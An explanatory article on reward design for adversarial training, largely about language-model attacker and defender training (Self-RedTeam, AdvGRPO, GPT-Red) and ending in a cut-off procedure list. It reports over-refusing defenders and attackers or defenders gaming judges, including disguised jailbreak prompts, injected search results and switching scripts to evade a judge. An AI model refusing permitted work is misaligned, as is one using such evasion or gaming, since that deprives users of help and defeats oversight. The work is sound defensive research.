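The remedies are different starting policies, human examples, varied environments and opponents from outside the training run. Researchers likewise train language-model attackers against many defenders so that the attackers don't rely on one trick. However, *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play searches for the most robust solution, not every way to beat a given opponent. A designer who needs a catalogue of attacks should search for variety directly, because an effective attack may never appear in a league that has found an easier one.

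### Opponents that cooperate

Two agents that are supposed to compete may learn to leave each other alone, even without communicating. Suppose an attacker earns 1 for every step it keeps a foothold in a network and 20 for taking down the main server, which ends the episode. The defender earns 1 for every step the server runs and loses 5 for each attempt to remove the attacker. In an episode of 100 steps, an attacker that takes down the server at step 10 earns 30, but one that never does earns 100. The defender also earns 100 if it leaves the quiet attacker alone. The log then contains no successful attacks, but the defender has learned nothing about stopping one and would not resist an intruder who tried to take down the server.

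If both sides' returns rise together, that is a sign they are cooperating. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, so the simplest remedy is to make the rewards zero-sum, or at least to stop rewarding the attacker for waiting. With three or more sides, two can still cooperate against a third even if the rewards add up to zero.

Agents may avoid fighting without cooperating. Greco's zero-sum fighter agents landed no shots in their evaluation games, although they could not both gain from holding back. A better test is to replace one side with an opponent from a separate training run. An agent that has learned to defend itself should do about as well against a new opponent of similar strength, whereas one that has relied on its partner's restraint will probably do much worse.

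## Reward language models that attack and defend in training

Developers also use trained opponents to make language models harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, writes text meant to make another model, the defender, break its rules. Usually a third model, the judge, reads the exchange and scores both sides. In a jailbreak, a user gets the defender to give harmful help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, text from someone with less authority, such as the author of a web page the defender reads, overrides instructions from the defender's user or developer.

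Both sides can collect reward without learning anything useful. The defender can refuse everything, and the attacker can break the rules of the exercise.

### The defender that refuses everything

Suppose 80% of training prompts are attacks, the defender earns 1 for each attack it resists, and nothing else earns reward. A defender that refuses every prompt averages 0.8, which is the maximum. A defender that resists every attack and also answers every harmless question averages 0.8 too, so the reward doesn't favor it. Now suppose half the prompts are harmless, and a helpful answer to one also earns 1. A defender that refuses everything then averages 0.5, while one that handles both kinds of prompt correctly averages 1.

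Whether a defender gains by refusing everything depends on the share of benign prompts as well as the reward for answering them. If each correct response earns 1 and each error earns 0, a defender that handles 75% of both attacks and benign prompts correctly averages 0.75. When 80% of prompts are attacks, it would do better by refusing everything, which averages 0.8. When half are attacks, any accuracy above 50% beats refusing everything.

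This failure also occurs in practice. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested latent adversarial training, an earlier defence, on a small Llama model. The defence almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of benign prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Their own method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model to play both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt to disguise its purpose, or a benign prompt to make it look suspicious. Leaving aside two smaller terms, the rewards for the defender and the attacker are

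R_D = h + f and R_A = −(h + f).

The term h is positive if the response is harmless and negative if it is harmful. The term f is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, and negative if it does the opposite. If both terms have size 1, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
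| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of 1 out of a possible 2, while one that answers everything averages 0. To do better than refusing everything, a defender has to classify more than two-thirds of each kind of prompt correctly.

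Liu and colleagues trained on 26,000 prompts, half of them benign, and had the attacker rewrite half of each kind. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak test set fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. The model still answered 97.9% of disguised benign prompts, down from 99.2% before training.

However, in the table, the defender earns 2 for any answer to a benign prompt that isn't a refusal, even a useless one. When Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these rewards alone, its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training on the model's own earlier answers restored the win rate to 38.1%, but raised the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from 27.2% to 37.2%.

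The benign prompts also need to resemble attacks. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained one defender on plainly worded harmful prompts, with no attacker to disguise them. It answered 99.6% of ordinary benign prompts, but only 49.6% of benign prompts written to look like attacks, down from 99.2% before training. It had probably learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious. When a trained attacker rewrote both harmful and benign prompts during training, the defender answered 96.8% of the benign prompts that looked like attacks.

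### Rewarding helpful answers by degree

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, replaced the yes-or-no judgement of refusals with a graded score for helpfulness. The defender maximises

E_attacks[1 − A] + E_benign[H],

where E is an average over prompts of that kind. A measures how far the response fulfils the attacker's harmful request, and H measures how relevant and detailed an answer to a benign prompt is. Both run from 0 to 1. Refusing everything earns 1 + 0, half of the maximum of 2, and a useless answer to a benign prompt earns little.

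The learning method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A defender that refuses a benign prompt every time therefore learns nothing from it. This makes benign prompts better at keeping a defender from refusing everything than at correcting one that already does. Bullwinkel and colleagues started from a helpful model, and its helpfulness score stayed high throughout training.

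They compared their method, AdvGRPO, with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). All the defenders started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Two further test sets are DAN, which contains jailbreaks, and XSTest, which contains benign prompts.

| Defender | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, DAN | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Benign prompts answered, XSTest |
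|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks, while AdvGRPO answered more of the benign XSTest prompts. Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust, but the defender also refused more of the benign prompts in WildJailbreak. Small differences in the table don't mean much. The figures for the first three defenders come from Paulus and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues reported 96.0% on XSTest for their own 7-billion-parameter defender, which scores 82.8% in this table.

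### The attacker that breaks the rules of the exercise

An attacker can win by replacing a difficult request with an easier one. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a bonus for preserving the original prompt's intent and deducts the same amount if it doesn't. As with any penalty, the attacker may still gain more reward from changing the intent than it loses. Paulus and colleagues instead have a judge compare two attacks and choose a winner, and an attack that changes the meaning of the request can never beat one that preserves it.

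Attackers found other shortcuts. In longer conversations, attackers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments often started answering the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to do so. The researchers scored the attacker's prompt zero when its formatting suggested this. They also gave the defender zero if it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which would have been an easy way to evade the judge.

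*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the most extensive published system of this kind. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, mainly to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. In each round, the system chooses a defender, an ordinary task for it, a harmful goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place.

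A real attacker might control one web page, but not the defender's search tool or its user's private settings. Programs and language models therefore check whether GPT-Red edited only the part of the task it was allowed to, and sometimes check the attack's format and length. An attack that fails these checks earns zero reward.

The check for invalid attacks has to become more reliable as the defender improves. Suppose a successful attack earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, and the check misses 5% of invalid attacks, which then always succeed. Invalid attacks earn 0.05 on average. Early in training, when 30% of valid attacks succeed, those earn 0.30, so the attacker gains nothing by cheating. Once the defender stops 97% of valid attacks, they earn only 0.03, and cheating becomes the better strategy.

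GPT-Red's training checks separately whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task. A defender that stops work at the first suspicious sentence may deny the attacker its reward, but it also loses the reward for completing the task. Each attacked task therefore discourages the defender from refusing everything, without a separate set of benign prompts. The defender must still be able to complete the task, so an attacker that replaces an image must preserve the information the user asked about.

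For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues use a graded score for how close the defender's response comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise the score and the defender to lower it. Like other dense rewards, the score lets the attacker learn from partial success. Two filters block easy ways to raise the score. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden information and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

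Even with the filters, attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in tasks where a program checks whether the defender followed its instructions. In these cases, the program marks a reasonable reply as a violation. Training the defender on such cases teaches it to satisfy the program, which may not make it any safer.

### Trained attackers and several defenders

Wallace and colleagues ran controlled experiments with a smaller defender to test whether the attacker also needs to learn. They compared an attacker trained by self-play with two frozen attackers, one of which could refine its attacks by querying the defender. The defender facing the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. That attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack, then recovered as the attacker found another.

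Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

Wen and colleagues obtained a less clear result. Their defender trained against a frozen attacker let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. But it answered only 81.2% of the benign prompts in XSTest, while the other defender answered 94.5%. In that experiment, training against a learning attacker improved the balance between safety and usefulness, but training against a frozen one can look better if the designer measures only resistance to attacks.

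The attacker's starting strength also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if neither model is trained for its role beforehand, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded 21.8% of the time on average with this preparation and 32.1% without it. The evidence is weak because they trained only three defenders of each kind, and the success rate without the preparation had a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points.

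In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained in self-play against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding several defenders with different strengths restored variety, much as a varied population of opponents does in games. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

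The other projects had mixed results on how much a single learning defender keeps attacks varied. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. But AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed its range of strategies even though its defender was learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage the attacker to vary its wording, but neither restored variety in its strategies. They suggest rewarding attacks that use a different strategy from previous ones.

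### What zero-sum and asymmetric rewards get wrong

It seems natural to give the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, but a defender can fail without doing anything the attacker was supposed to achieve. Paulus and colleagues use the example of an attack that makes the defender produce gibberish. Suppose a response to a harmful prompt earns the defender 1 if it deflects the request safely and 0 otherwise. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer:

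| Response to a harmful prompt | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame-style attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AdvGame gives the attacker its own objective, which is to make the defender comply with harmful prompts and deflect benign ones. The attacker gains nothing from gibberish in either case, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. Self-RedTeam's zero-sum reward is less vulnerable to gibberish than the one in the table, because it scores harm and refusal separately. A harmful answer earns the attacker 2, but gibberish that the judge labels harmless earns it 0.

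As in games, zero-sum rewards keep the two sides from cooperating. For this reason, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) converts a single harm score from 1 to 5 into complementary rewards for the attacker and defender. The attacker gets 0 for a score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 3, and 1 for a score of 5. But the defender earns the full harm-based reward by refusing, so the designer also needs to reward helpfulness.

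Liu and colleagues also use the zero-sum form to prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If one prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by always refusing. The proof assumes that a refusal never earns a negative reward, and "safe" means that the judge rates the response safe. The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

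Asymmetric rewards can fail to discourage attacks when the same outcome benefits both sides. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 for obtaining private data and the defender gets 1 for completing its user's task. A defender that completes the task and also leaks the data gives both sides their full reward, so it has no reason to resist. The designer can prevent both sides from winning by rewarding the defender only if it completes the task and the attack fails. Both sides may still get nothing, for example if the defender abandons the task.

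### When the judge is wrong

An error by the judge can mislead both players, because the same verdict often determines both rewards. In the Self-RedTeam table, when the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, it gets −2 and the attacker gets +2. If the judge mistakes the answer for harmless, both get 0. If it also mistakes the prompt for benign, the defender gets +2 and the attacker gets −2. Training then teaches the defender to give the harmful answer and the attacker to stop writing such prompts, so neither will expose the judge's errors later.

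The opposite error makes the defender too cautious. If the judge consistently marks harmless answers about medication as harmful, the defender learns to refuse questions about it, and the attacker learns to ask them.

Consistent errors are worse than random ones because a model can learn the pattern behind them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge model rejected good answers in a consistent pattern, the model trained on its verdicts learned the same mistake. Where the judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse, and a jury of several judges didn't remove the problem.

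Designers can also easily overestimate how good a judge is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 examples of software projects. It agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Designers therefore need to check the judge on examples that they didn't use to adjust it, including attacks from late in training.

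An unreliable judge can also make the attacker look stronger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack method that optimises a judge's score may find text that the judge wrongly marks as a success, without obtaining harmful information. A high success rate then partly reflects the judge's errors.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. They trained a defender with one judge and tested it with another, used separate judges for attacks that adapt to the defender, and included tests with predefined labels. The defender's safety improved in each case. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks, but it can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share. People should also read a sample of the exchanges, especially those that earned either side an unusually high reward.

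### Attackers unlike those in training

Wen and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter defender against several kinds of attack. The automated methods in the table were not part of its training.

| Test | Successful attacks before training | Successful attacks after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of disguised prompts | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Automated method that the trained defender resisted best | 43.9% | 11.3% |
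| Automated method that it resisted worst | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Conversations over several turns, best of ten strategies | 94.9% | 85.4% |

The tests used different prompts and judges, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the first and last is very large. Robustness carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but was much weaker against an attacker that could adapt over a conversation and try ten strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar weakness against the DAN jailbreaks, and suggest their attacker's narrow range of tactics may explain it.

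The results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, are much stronger, but they are the developer's own figures. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one.

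They then gave GPT-Red scenarios from a 2025 public competition and let it develop new attacks. Fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, counting one that a manual check found had been misgraded. On a particularly difficult class of direct prompt injections, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to this.

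An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when fewer than 4% of attacks work. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about a third of the time. This isn't an estimate of the risk to users, because real attempts aren't independent and GPT-5.6 faced these attacks without the additional safeguards that surround it in products. But GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red, the attacker used in this test, which had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

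## Let behaviour adapt while the objective stays fixed

If an agent never changes, its opponents will eventually learn to beat it. The designer therefore has to decide what may change: the agent's behaviour, the reward it learns from, or the objective people use to judge both.

| Layer | Example from network defence | Who or what changes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which machine to restore after an alert | The learning algorithm | At every training update |
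| Reward | −1 for each compromised machine | The designer, or an automatic search that scores rewards by the objective | Between training runs, or at planned points within one |
| Objective | Remove intruders within an hour and keep the service running | The people responsible for the network | Rarely, by an explicit decision |

No automatic process should be able to change the objective, because lowering the standard is usually the easiest way to improve a score. Suppose a defender removes 90% of intrusions within an hour, until a new kind of intruder cuts that to 60%. A search that can also adjust the time limit might extend it to a day and raise the score to 95%, although the defender is no better. People may have good reasons to extend the limit, but they should do so knowingly and rescore older agents under the new limit.

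### Why the best reward can differ from the objective

If the designer can measure the objective during training, it seems obvious to use it as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that this can be a mistake. They start with a particular learning agent, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments. The optimal reward is

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

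where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) scores that history by the objective.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score rose by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and this one led to the highest score:

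| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry almost all the time, so the top row mattered most. That row amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a thirst penalty, and scores were highest when that penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the animal didn't eat often enough.

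An ideal learner could work out the value of water from the score alone, but the animal had only 75,000 steps and a simple learning method, so a direct reward for avoiding thirst helped. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) adds that a different reward can partly make up for an agent's limited view of its environment. The same effect probably explains why Bates and colleagues' network defenders learned better from a simple bonus than from a penalty close to the evaluation score.

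The optimal reward depends on the learner and its environments. A new opponent or a longer training run can change which reward is best, even if the objective stays the same.

### Searching for a reward

Finding a good reward automatically takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward, and the outer loop scores the trained agent by the objective.

```
fix the objective F, the limits and the evaluation opponents
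propose an initial set of rewards
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each candidate reward r:
        train several new agents on r, with different random seeds
        play each agent against the evaluation opponents
        score(r) = average of F over those games
    keep the best rewards and create variations of them
retrain the best few rewards with fresh seeds
choose the one with the highest new score
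```

Searching for a reward takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training runs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used 1,560 runs of about two million steps each to choose among 240 rewards for small puzzles with keys and doors.

Metoyer's results also show why the last two lines of the loop matter. The three best candidates from an adaptive search scored between 0.68 and 0.71. When Metoyer retrained agents with fresh seeds, these candidates' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and all three ended up below the best candidate from a random search. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky candidates, but that may not fully explain the drop, since the finalists from the random search improved on retesting.

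### Capture the flag

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents are an early example of using this approach against opponents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained the agents to play in teams of two in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). A team scores by carrying the opposing flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

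A reward for winning alone taught the agents nothing. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, so each of 30 agents had its own table **w** that converted those points into rewards. The inner loop trained an agent to maximise its expected internal reward, and the outer loop selected tables by the chance of winning:

inner: maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ **w**(ρₜ)] by changing the policy

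outer: maximise P(the agent's team wins) by changing **w**

Here ρₜ is the number of game points the agent receives at step t. The system periodically compared pairs of agents. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's policy and table, and each copied value had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent then played 1,000 games before its table could change again. DeepMind's (2019) summary describes the same division, with the system optimising internal rewards directly for winning.

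The agents clearly outperformed strong human players on unfamiliar maps. A baseline agent that used the game's default points as its reward levelled off below that standard. But the baseline also lacked the varied population and parts of the network design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours of practice on one complex map, the testers could win consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their own movements to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. The training objective was always to win, but the agents had trained on random maps against opponents who never had six hours to study them on one map.

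### Rewards written by language models

More recent systems search over program code instead of tables of numbers. Eureka (2024) prompts a language model with a task description and the environment's code to write candidate reward functions. It trains agents on the candidates, then returns the results to the model to improve the best one. In *RF-Agent* (2026), those results include the values of each part of the reward during training, success rates and episode lengths. RF-Agent also arranges its attempts in a search tree so it can return to a promising earlier version. *EvoNav* (2026) starts from a simple template with a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. The language model can then add components, adjust their weights or change the formula.

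*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) cites a system of this kind that raised success on a car-racing task from 9% to 74%. But much of the evidence comes from tasks without an opponent. EvoNav is for robot navigation, and *MLREF* (2026) compares its method with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks that involve moving a body or handling objects. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the language model in such systems is used only during training, so the finished agent cannot respond to a particular opponent.

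A designer who uses these methods in a contested environment has to include opponents in the outer loop and test every candidate reward against the same ones. A reward whose agents win 80% of games against last month's opponents may be worse than one whose agents win 70% against this month's. The designer also needs a score that is close to the objective. *R^2E* (2026), in its review of earlier systems, notes that Revolve uses human feedback to rate agents' behaviour. Human feedback costs more than a formula, but it can help when no formula captures what people want.

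One way to limit the harm from a badly written reward is to use it only as a potential, since potential-based shaping preserves the game's equilibria. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for simulated football in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They turn the state of the match into an image, and the potential is how closely a vision-language model rates that image as matching a sentence about good play. During training, another model uses replays to select the next potential from a prepared list. The guarantee also covers potentials that change over time, so these switches don't alter the equilibria.

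### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) uses a different condition to protect the equilibria. It replaces a sparse reward with a dense one that a neural network learns during training. The new reward must rank every pair of possible histories in the same order as the original. If this holds for every agent, whatever fixed policies the others follow, each agent's best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

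The proof is simple because it assumes a deterministic environment. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each of the agent's policies leads to exactly one history. The best policy leads to the highest-ranked history, which is the same under both rewards.

This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe move always earns 1, while a bold move earns 3 or 0 depending on which of two equally likely replies the opponent makes. The bold move is better on average, by 1.5 to 1. A learned reward that raises the 1 to 2 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but makes the safe move better, by 2 to 1.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to opponents who randomise, as they must at equilibrium in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

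The guarantee also requires the rankings to match exactly, but a trained network only approximates them. ARMS trains the network on pairs of 16-step segments to give a higher total to the segment that earned more of the original reward.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a cooperative task. Agents on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles had to reach one destination after another without blocking each other. They earned a small reward for each waypoint on their route, but received these rewards only once every 20 steps. The table shows results with the simpler of two learning algorithms.

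| Training reward | Waypoint reward collected, 16 agents | Collisions per step on unseen maps, 32 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original delayed reward | 1,213 | 7.8 |
| Original plus a hand-designed potential | 1,307 | 6.6 |
| ARMS | 2,156 | 4.3 |

Although the first column looks excellent, the 16 ARMS agents in it together reached only about one destination every two 256-step episodes. Agents could collect a waypoint reward half the time by stepping back and forth. After Abboud and Gal made the agents explore more, 16 agents reached about eight destinations an episode. An outer search would have caught the problem immediately by counting destinations, but would have missed it if it scored agents by the waypoint reward.

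### Exploits that the search never met

Even a search that uses the right score can select only against failures that occur during the search. Metoyer's chosen reward gave the agent bonuses for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing things. On a puzzle that wasn't part of the search, agents with this reward had an average success rate of 46% over training, compared with 0.4% for agents that received only the task reward.

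Metoyer then added an action that reset the counters behind the bonuses and immediately gave the agent any remaining bonus, up to about 0.64. On a puzzle from the original search, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%. Agents without bonuses had averaged 29% in separate runs. The reset action hadn't existed during the search, so nothing in the search favoured a reward that could withstand it.

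This is one reward on one puzzle, but the same thing could easily happen with an opponent. If a network defender earns a bonus for each new alert it inspects, an intruder can supply alerts indefinitely. A search with a fixed set of quiet intruders would never reveal the problem. It is therefore worth including in the outer loop at least one opponent that learns to exploit each candidate.

### When the competition changes every round

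Evolution under competition goes further, because each winner becomes part of the test for its successors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that could beat all the previous winners together.

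In a battle of N warriors over T steps, those still running share N/T points at each step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The formula never changes, but the behaviour that scores well depends on the growing list of opponents, so a score from round eight can't be compared with one from round three. To measure progress, Kumar and colleagues tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that the winners hadn't trained against.

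Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written opponents. Of those opponents, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but most warriors were specialists, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9% of the opponents. When the researchers instead evolved warriors against earlier winners over many rounds, the new winners beat or tied with a growing share of unfamiliar opponents. One of the warriors they show beat 80% of them. Using up to ten past winners as opponents, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

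These results support keeping past winners, as the leagues in StarCraft did. They don't show that the later warriors were hard to exploit, because the human-written warriors couldn't adapt. The method also gives each new winner less influence than the one before, so a designer worried about rare but serious attacks should give recent or dangerous winners more weight, much as AlphaStar's league favoured difficult opponents.

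### Learning after deployment

The game testers beat the capture-the-flag agents on one map because the agents couldn't change their routes. Letting an agent keep learning after deployment would help, but an opponent who knows the agent is learning can choose what it learns from.

Suppose a defender guards a north and a south entrance and estimates what share of attacks come from the north. The estimate starts at 50%, and each attack moves it a tenth of the way towards 100% if the attack came from the north, or towards 0% if it came from the south. An intruder makes 20 harmless attacks on the north entrance, which raises the estimate to 94%. The defender moves most of its attention there, and the intruder then makes the real attack from the south. The defender was misled because the intruder chose which attacks it saw, even though every observation was accurate and the reward was correct.

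Slower learning makes this harder. If each attack moves the estimate only a hundredth of the remaining way to 100%, 20 attacks raise it to just 59%. But if attackers really switch to the north entrance, the slower learner needs 161 attacks to reach 90%, compared with 16 for the faster one.

An opponent can also exploit the agent's forgetting by dropping an attack for several months and bringing it back once the agent can no longer counter it. An agent that learns after deployment therefore needs an archive of old opponents to train against, as in league training.

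It is usually safer to freeze the agent between releases. The designer can record its encounters, retrain a copy against both new and archived opponents, and release the copy once it passes its tests. Opponents can study a frozen agent, so releases need to be reasonably frequent. Choosing at random among several tested policies also makes the agent harder to predict.

### A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

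In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by simply going right.

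Another 2022 example, from Shah and colleagues, is closer to a contested environment. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it now received negative rewards. An opponent who notices this habit can mislead the agent by taking the partner's place.

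An agent that defends a network could fail in the same way. If every intrusion in training sets off an alert, the agent may learn to clear alerts instead of removing intruders. An intruder who avoids setting off alerts would go unopposed. To find such habits before deployment, the designer has to separate things that always occurred together in training, for example by adding intrusions that set off no alert and false alerts.

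When an agent fails against a new opponent, comparing its reward with its objective score helps to show which layer is at fault:

| Reward in the new situation | Objective score | Probable fault | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The policy | Retrain against the new opponent with the same reward |
| High | Low | The reward | Revise the reward |
| Low | High | The reward, which penalises good behaviour | Revise the reward |
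| High | High, but people object to the result | The objective | Ask the people responsible to reconsider it |

Revising the reward in the first case would probably be a mistake, because it already identified the behaviour as bad.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward may also fail to cover a situation that its designer never considered. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of a complete statement of it. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environments. If r̃ is the written reward, r* the true one and M the training environments, then

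P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true reward of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M, and β reflects how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. If several of them would have led to the same choice in training, the written reward can't tell them apart.

Suppose a designer penalises a defender by 1 for each compromised machine, but none of the training networks has a backup server. The true penalty for losing one might be 1, 5 or 20, and the designer considers these equally likely. The written reward gives no evidence to favour any of them, so the average stays at about 8.7. An intruder is about to take over a backup server, and isolating it would incur a penalty of 6 for lost service. An agent that follows the written reward lets the intruder take the server, since 6 is more than 1. An agent that uses the average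 isolates it, as does one that plans for the worst case.

This caution is useful when opponents create the unfamiliar situations, but opponents can also exploit it. If the defender isolates every machine it doesn't recognise, an intruder can shut down the network by making ordinary machines look unfamiliar, without compromising anything. The designer therefore needs to limit the total disruption from cautious actions and have the agent ask a person once it reaches that limit.

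The training opponents are part of M, so the designer should keep a record of them with the reward. A reward that worked well against intruders who steal data is weak evidence of how the agent should treat intruders who destroy it. Inverse reward design also doesn't correct goal misgeneralisation, because a better estimate of the true reward doesn't change what an already trained policy has learned. The original experiments used small grid worlds without opponents, so the method's value in contested environments is largely untested.

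### Revising a reward in use

A team that maintains a deployed agent should agree on a procedure for changing the agent's reward before an opponent makes a change necessary. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. **Decide whether the reward is at fault.** The team should start a review if the objective score drops below an agreed level against any important opponent, or if the reward rises while the objective score falls. Other triggers are an unacceptable tactic and a situation in which plausible versions of the objective call for different actions. A defeat by a new opponent is a reason to investigate, but retraining with the same reward may be enough.

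2. **Freeze everything else.** The objective, limits, grader and evaluation opponents should stay the same during the review. The deployed agent should stop learning, and operators should go back to an earlier approved version if the current one is unsafe.

3. **Compare the old and revised rewards fairly.** The team should train agents on both, with the same new opponents, computing budget and number of random seeds. Otherwise, an improvement that came from the new opponents might look like an effect of the new reward.

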